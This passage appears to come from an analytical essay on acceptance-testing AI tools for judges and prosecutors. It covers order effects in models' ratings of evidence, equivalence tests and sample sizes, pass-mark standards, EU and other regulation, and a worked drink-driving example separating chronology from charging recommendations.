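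Withholding answers also helps the judge least in close cases, where she may most want help. She could resubmit the file until the tool gave an answer, so the tool would need to count earlier attempts and show her that it had already withheld an answer.

### Showing the judge how answers vary

Most chat products show one answer at a time, so a judge cannot easily see whether a second run would give the same answer. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that this design causes some of the problems with judges' use of models. Their examples are the two cases in which Judge Newsom consulted chatbots and described the results in concurrences (separate opinions by a judge who agrees with the outcome).

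In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, the question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as landscaping. Newsom reported that ChatGPT and Google's Bard both suggested it might, although Bard was more hesitant. Google had replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the court published the opinion.

In March 2025, Nielsen and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 the question ten times each. They used ChainForge, a free program that sends one question to several models many times and saves the answers with the date. All ten of GPT-4's answers were "yes" or leaned that way, while all ten of Gemini's leaned towards "no".

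Nielsen and colleagues suggest that collecting more answers might have alerted Newsom to the problem. In their own results, however, ten runs of either model alone would have looked like firm support for one side. Only comparing the two models revealed the disagreement.

Newsom took more care in *United States v. Deleon*, the criminal case about the phrase "physically restrained", where he asked three models ten times each what the phrase means. The wording of the 30 answers varied, but he found that they shared a "common core" in which restraint requires tangible force applied by a person or a device. This consistency made him more confident that the answer was correct.

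Nielsen and colleagues repeated the experiment and used software to highlight similar sentences in the 30 answers. The common core appeared in every answer, and it appeared again when they collected 100 answers. A second display faded the repeated words so that the differences stood out. A judge could use the highlighting to check for agreement and the faded display to look for a qualification that only a few answers mention.

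They reject Newsom's inference that consistent answers are correct, and cite evidence that consistent but wrong answers can lead people to doubt their own correct beliefs. Newsom also didn't vary the wording of the question, although ChainForge makes this easy.

The same design could display a guilt rating. The screen would show 3.54 with the exonerating evidence last and 4.77 with the incriminating evidence last, instead of a single rating of 4.16. It would also show how much the ratings varied between runs in each order. The judge could open one answer from each order and see which document the model had treated differently. No published trial appears to have tested whether this improves judges' decisions. It might make them more careful, or they might settle on whichever answer matched their first impression.

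Nielsen and colleagues also worry about which cases judges bring to a model. They draw a comparison with George Priest and Benjamin Klein's 1984 argument that clear disputes tend to settle and close ones reach court. Judges may likewise turn to a model mainly when the law and their own judgment leave them unsure. Nobody has tested this on judges, but child protection workers relied more on an algorithm when they were uncertain about a family. If judges do the same, they will submit more close cases than a random sample would contain, and the model's answers will probably vary more than tests on ordinary cases suggest.

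## Setting a pass mark and deciding what the tool may do

Judges may bring their closest cases to a model, so a court should test it on close cases too. A court or prosecutor's office should choose the test cases, and make several other decisions, before it runs any tests. Anyone who decides after seeing the results can usually find a choice that lets the tool pass.

### The steps of an acceptance test

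1. Name the use. "Help with criminal files" is too vague to test, but "recommend whether to charge, from the police file alone" is specific enough.
2. Choose cases that represent this use, including close ones.
3. Fix the largest shift the office will tolerate, and write it down.
4. Run the tests on the exact product and version that staff will use, with its system prompt, legal database and settings.
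5. Report the result for each case as well as the average.
6. Test again after every change to the model, the prompt or the database.

Closed files are the obvious source of cases, provided the tester removes the outcome and anything that reveals it. A charging test should include files in which nobody has yet argued the suspect's side, because several models were easily swayed by a one-sided argument. The office could find close cases by having two experienced prosecutors read each file separately, then keeping a large share of the files on which they disagree.

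*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites a finding by Temkit that also supports including close cases. In 12 models, favourable or unfavourable judgments earlier in a conversation shifted later judgments of the same item, mostly when the model was uncertain about it. A tester who put all the files through one conversation would confuse this influence with the effect under test, so each trial should start in a new conversation. If staff would work through a morning's files in one conversation, the office should test that procedure too.

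The office should also keep the test files from the vendor, who could otherwise adjust the product to pass only on those files.

### How large a shift to tolerate

Suppose an office charges every case that the model rates 5 or higher. For a small shift in the ratings,

share of decisions changed ≈ shift × share of files per rating point near the threshold

If each rating point around the threshold contains about 10% of files, a shift of 0.3 points changes about 3% of charging decisions. In an office with 10,000 files a year, that is 300 suspects for whom the charging decision depends on the order of the documents. An office that could defend changes in only 1% of decisions would have to set its tolerance at 0.1 points.

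Using the formula requires the office's own distribution of ratings, which a trial on a few hundred past files would supply. With this formula, choosing the tolerance also means deciding how people may be affected, so the head of the office should choose it. A vendor or statistician can only work out how much testing the chosen tolerance would require.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

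A test with too few runs can miss a real shift, so finding no statistically significant difference between the two orders does not show that the tool is stable. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and the order of the evidence shifts them by half a point, a test with 20 runs in each order will find no significant difference about two times in three. If a nonsignificant result were enough to pass, a vendor could improve its product's chances by doing fewer runs.

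The mistake is common among researchers. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect". Almost all of them had drawn that conclusion from a non-significant result. He recommends a method from drug research, where a company may need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester assumes that the shift is at least as large as the tolerance, and passes the tool only if the results are strong enough to reject that assumption. With a tolerance of 0.3, this takes two one-sided tests, one to rule out a shift of +0.3 or more and another to rule out a shift of −0.3 or less. At the usual 5% significance level, the tool passes both if the whole 90% confidence interval for the shift lies between −0.3 and +0.3.

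Here are three invented results, all with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Runs per order | Observed shift | Usual test | 90% confidence interval | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | Not significant (p = .21) | −0.13 to 0.93 | Fail |
| 240 | 0.05 | Not significant (p = .58) | −0.10 to 0.20 | Pass |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | Significant (p = .002) | 0.05 to 0.15 | Pass |

The 20-run test fails because its interval includes shifts of almost a full point. The 2,000-run test detects a real shift, but one too small to matter to an office that has accepted shifts of up to 0.3 points.

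#### How many runs

Let s be the standard deviation of the ratings between runs and δ the tolerance. If the true shift is zero, the number of runs needed in each order is about

n = 2 × (z_α + z_β/2)² × s² / δ²

Here z_α and z_β/2 are values from the normal distribution. For a 5% significance level and 90% power (a 90% chance that a tool with no shift will pass), both are 1.645. With a standard deviation of 1 and a tolerance of 0.3, the formula gives 2 × 3.29² / 0.09, or about 240 runs in each order.

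| Tolerance | Runs per order if s = 1 | Runs per order if s = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87 | 37 |
| 0.3 | 241 | 102 |
| 0.1 | 2,165 | 915 |

The two standard deviations are roughly those of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 when they rated the same Polish case repeatedly. A steadier model needs fewer test runs. The tolerance matters even more, since cutting it to a third multiplies the number of runs by nine.

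A tool with a small but acceptable shift will fail more than 10% of the time. With 240 runs and a true shift of 0.1, it passes only about 70% of the time. A vendor who is confident in its product should therefore want more runs.

A tool whose true shift is exactly 0.3 still has a 5% chance of passing. If a vendor submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The office should therefore keep a record of failed attempts. The contract should require the vendor to announce every change and keep the approved version running until the office has tested the new one.

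### More runs do not replace more cases

The 240 runs describe only one file, so the office also has to decide how many files to test.

Suppose a tester tries 100 files in two orders, with enough runs to settle each recommendation, and none of the recommendations changes. If the true share of files that flip is f, the chance of seeing no flips in N randomly chosen files is (1 − f)^N. The largest f that would still produce this result 5% of the time is

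f = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3 / N

For 100 files this is about 3%. An office that wants to rule out a rate above 1% needs about 300 files without a flip. If the tester has added close cases, the figure applies to that harder mixture, and the office has to reweight the results to estimate the rate in its ordinary caseload.

The office should report the results case by case, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in an average. But if it runs 100 separate tests, each with 90% power, even a perfectly stable tool would fail about ten, so the office has to decide beforehand how to treat failures. It could repeat each failed test once with four times as many runs and accept the second result. Repeating a test until the tool passed would make the result meaningless.

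Testing each of 100 files 240 times in each of two orders takes 48,000 runs. This is affordable for one-page summaries, but perhaps not for 300-page files. A cheaper plan is to start with a few runs on each of several hundred files to estimate the overall flip rate, and save the 240-run tests for files that the model rates near the threshold.

### Should the standard be a judge or zero?

A tolerance of 0.3 is an absolute standard. A court could instead require the tool to be no worse than judges, or better than them. The order effects that Bessis and colleagues measured on the six Polish cases show that this choice can decide whether a tool passes. In Wojciechowski and colleagues' earlier experiment with the same cases, the 40 judges shifted by about 1.3 points.

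| Standard | GPT-4o (shift of about 1.5) | GPT-5.2 (shift of about 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than judges | Not shown, since the judges' figure is imprecise | Pass |
| Better than judges | Fail | Pass |
| Within 0.3 of zero | Fail | Fail |

GPT-5.2 fails the absolute standard because the published statistics imply a 90% interval of about 0.33 to 0.49 for its average shift. It would pass with a tolerance of 0.5.

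The argument for a human standard is that humans judge defendants now, so refusing a tool that is steadier than the judge because it is imperfect could leave defendants worse off. Lakens' method also works with this standard. The tester drops one of the two bounds and checks only that the tool's shift does not exceed the judges' by more than a set margin.

Measuring the judges is the hard part, because a judge who has read a case in one order can't read it afresh in the other. Each order therefore needs different judges, and judges disagree with each other far more than repeated runs of a model do. The Polish ratings of a single case had a standard deviation of about 3 points. By the formula above, showing that judges' shift on one case is within 0.3 points of zero would take more than 2,000 judges for each order, even if the true shift were zero. A court would have to accept a much wider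 margin or use a figure from somebody else's cases.

Researchers also make human standards sound stronger than they are. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* calls the judges' average sentence a "conservative benchmark" and wrongly infers that a model closer to it than the judges are must be closer to any plausible correct sentence. Suppose the judges' sentences average five years with a standard deviation of three, a model always gives three years, and the correct sentence is seven. The model is closer to the judges' average, but its squared distance from the correct sentence is 16, compared with an average of 13 for the judges.

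The better pass mark probably depends on whose work the tool replaces. If it prepares a chronology that a clerk would otherwise write, the clerk's work is the natural comparison. If it makes a recommendation on guilt, it doesn't replace the judge, who still decides and may lean the same way as the model after reading the same file in the same order. Even if the model alone is steadier than a judge alone, the two together may not be. A tolerance near zero is the safer standard until someone tests judges and models together.

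### What the law requires

#### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act permits the uses of AI it classifies as high-risk but attaches duties to them. These include systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to facts. According to Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity".

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system that drafts judgments as high-risk, for example, but not one that reconstructs a timeline from case evidence without evaluating the evidence or drawing conclusions from it. Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's high-risk classification. If a product combines several functions that together influence a decision, the Commission would classify the whole combination, so a vendor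 could not avoid the high-risk category by splitting a recommendation tool into parts that each seem harmless.

Prosecutors are harder to classify because the draft generally treats them as law enforcement, but a prosecutor's office may also count as a judicial authority if it is independent enough. High-risk uses in law enforcement include assessing the reliability of evidence, such as the credibility of a witness. On independence, the draft refers to a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice found that prosecutors in Lübeck and Zwickau were too exposed to influence from the executive to issue European arrest warrants as judicial authorities. A tool that matched undisputed facts to the elements of an offence might therefore be high-risk in an independent prosecutor's office but fall outside both high-risk categories in one that takes instructions from a ministry.

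Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider defined beforehand. These duties fit an acceptance test well, but neither article mentions the order of evidence or interim opinions, or sets a numerical threshold. Under a narrow reading, a provider could comply by testing accuracy only on files in their original order.

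The duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules for this category of high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The law firm Cobalt explains that the technical standards and the Commission's guidelines were not ready. The standards could still include stability tests, and the guidelines remain a draft.

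#### Other countries

Elsewhere, courts have mostly regulated judges' conduct rather than the tool's performance. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts issued interim guidance in July 2025 that cautioned federal judges against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. California's Judicial Council requires courts to adopt a policy before they use generative AI, and CalMatters reported that most of the state's superior courts now have one.

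The judiciary of England and Wales's AI guidance, updated in October 2025, holds judges personally responsible for material issued in their name. It accepts that AI may help summarise text but advises against relying on it for legal research or analysis. In India, the Kerala High Court's July 2025 policy goes further and forbids the state's district courts from using AI to reach findings, orders or judgments.

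In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a judge's use of ChatGPT in a case about an autistic child's medical costs. The court found no breach of due process because the judge had reached his decision before consulting the chatbot. It therefore did not have to ask whether ChatGPT would have given the same answer twice. The court also ordered the judiciary's governing council to prepare guidelines.

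China's Supreme People's Court said in a 2022 opinion that AI may not replace judges, that judges may use its output only for reference, and that judges bear the responsibility. Yicai reports that another of the court's opinions makes judges answerable for the quality of their cases for life. This gives judges a strong reason to check an AI draft, but they can't detect instability from a single draft.

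None of these rules appears to require a stability test. The EU's duty to test against predefined thresholds comes closest, but it takes effect more than a year from now. A rule that the judge must decide before seeing the tool's output can work without such a test, but the output's stability matters if she then lets it confirm or change her view.

### What vendors and courts disclose

A court could rely on a vendor's own tests if it could inspect them. Learned Hand has not published its results, although Klapper told CalMatters that people had tested the tool. He also said that a module for claims of racial bias in convictions would need to be evaluated for bias and developed jointly with the court. Those conditions would also be sensible for motions to suppress evidence, which the Los Angeles contract already covers.

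Los Angeles court officials would not describe in detail the criteria they are using to judge whether the tool can safely expand to criminal and family cases. Without those details, a defence lawyer can't tell whether the court has tested the tool with the same documents in a different order, or how large a change in the output it would accept.

A useful disclosure would fit on a page. It would name the product version, the use, the number and type of test files, the tolerance and the date the court set it, and list the shift for each file, including failures. The vendor would not have to reveal how its product works, and the court can describe a test file without identifying anyone in it. From December 2027, Article 15 will also require providers of high-risk systems to declare those systems' accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Those instructions could omit an order effect if the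 provider never measured one.

### One criminal file, two uses

Suppose a prosecutor's office wants to use a model in drink-driving cases like that of Krzysztof B., whom police saw leaving a car in a ditch. The model would have two jobs, preparing a chronology of the file and recommending whether to charge the suspect.

| | Chronology | Recommendation on charge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | On the page, for each entry | Depends on whom one believes |
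| What the tester compares | The entries from each order of the file | The ratings and recommendations from each order |
| Pass mark | No more errors or omissions than a clerk makes | Shift within 0.3, and a flip rate the office can defend |
| How a reader finds a fault | Opens the cited page, or notices a gap | Runs the file again in another order |

Models can be much better at extracting details from a case than at writing a judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested them on the exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1 extracted details such as dates, parties and procedural steps with more than 97% accuracy, but it scored 37 out of 100 on writing a judgment, and no model passed. The judges who marked Claude 4 Sonnet's judgment, which scored 30, warned that it "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". These are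 older models and a different area of law, but an office that had tested only extraction would have greatly overestimated their ability to write judgments.

Even 97% accuracy is too low for a chronology that nobody checks. If Krzysztof's file contained 40 dated events and the errors were independent, the model would get all 40 right only about 30% of the time. The office could still pass the tool if every entry linked to its page and staff corrected the errors faster than they could write the chronology themselves.

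Omissions are more dangerous than wrong dates. A chronology that includes the police report but omits the builder's account of seeing Krzysztof's friend take the wheel favours the prosecution, even if every sentence in it is true. The tester should shuffle the documents, generate the chronology perhaps 20 times, and look for entries that appear in only some versions. The product could also merge the versions, since a duplicate entry wastes only a few seconds, while a missing one may deprive the defendant of his best witness. Conflicting recommendations on whether to charge can't be merged this way.

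The wording of the entries also needs to be checked. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that generated text can obscure or remove emotion, and that a witness's evidence in court may differ markedly from a statement that a model wrote for her. Quoting the friend's words in the chronology would avoid some of this. Summarising his account as "friend claims to have driven" implies a judgment about his credibility, and under the Commission's draft the chronology might then no longer count as a mere timeline.

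For the recommendation, suppose the model's average rating is 4.7 when the friend's and the builder's testimony comes last and 5.3 when the police evidence does. The gap of 0.6 is twice the tolerance, and the two ratings fall on opposite sides of the charging threshold of 5. The tool fails on this file, although both memos may be accurate and well argued. If the same happened in more than a few files, the office should not allow the tool to make recommendations but should still allow it to prepare the chronology.

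A written refusal may not be enough, because if staff build the chronology in an ordinary chat window, anyone can type "should we charge him?" and the model will answer. The office could buy a version without a free-text box, or log the questions and review them. The approval should also state that it covers only chronologies, or a later reader may take it for a general endorsement of the model.

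The office could also use a model after someone has made the decision. The Commission's draft describes a tool that compares a judge's draft judgment with the file and lists facts the judgment does not address. It would exempt the tool from the high-risk duties if the tool does not suggest how to resolve those omissions. A prosecutor could run the same check on a charging memo, and in Krzysztof's case it might flag that the memo never mentions the builder. The order of the documents could still change which gaps the model finds. A missed gap would leave the memo as it was, provided the prosecutor did not take a short list as proof that she had covered everything.
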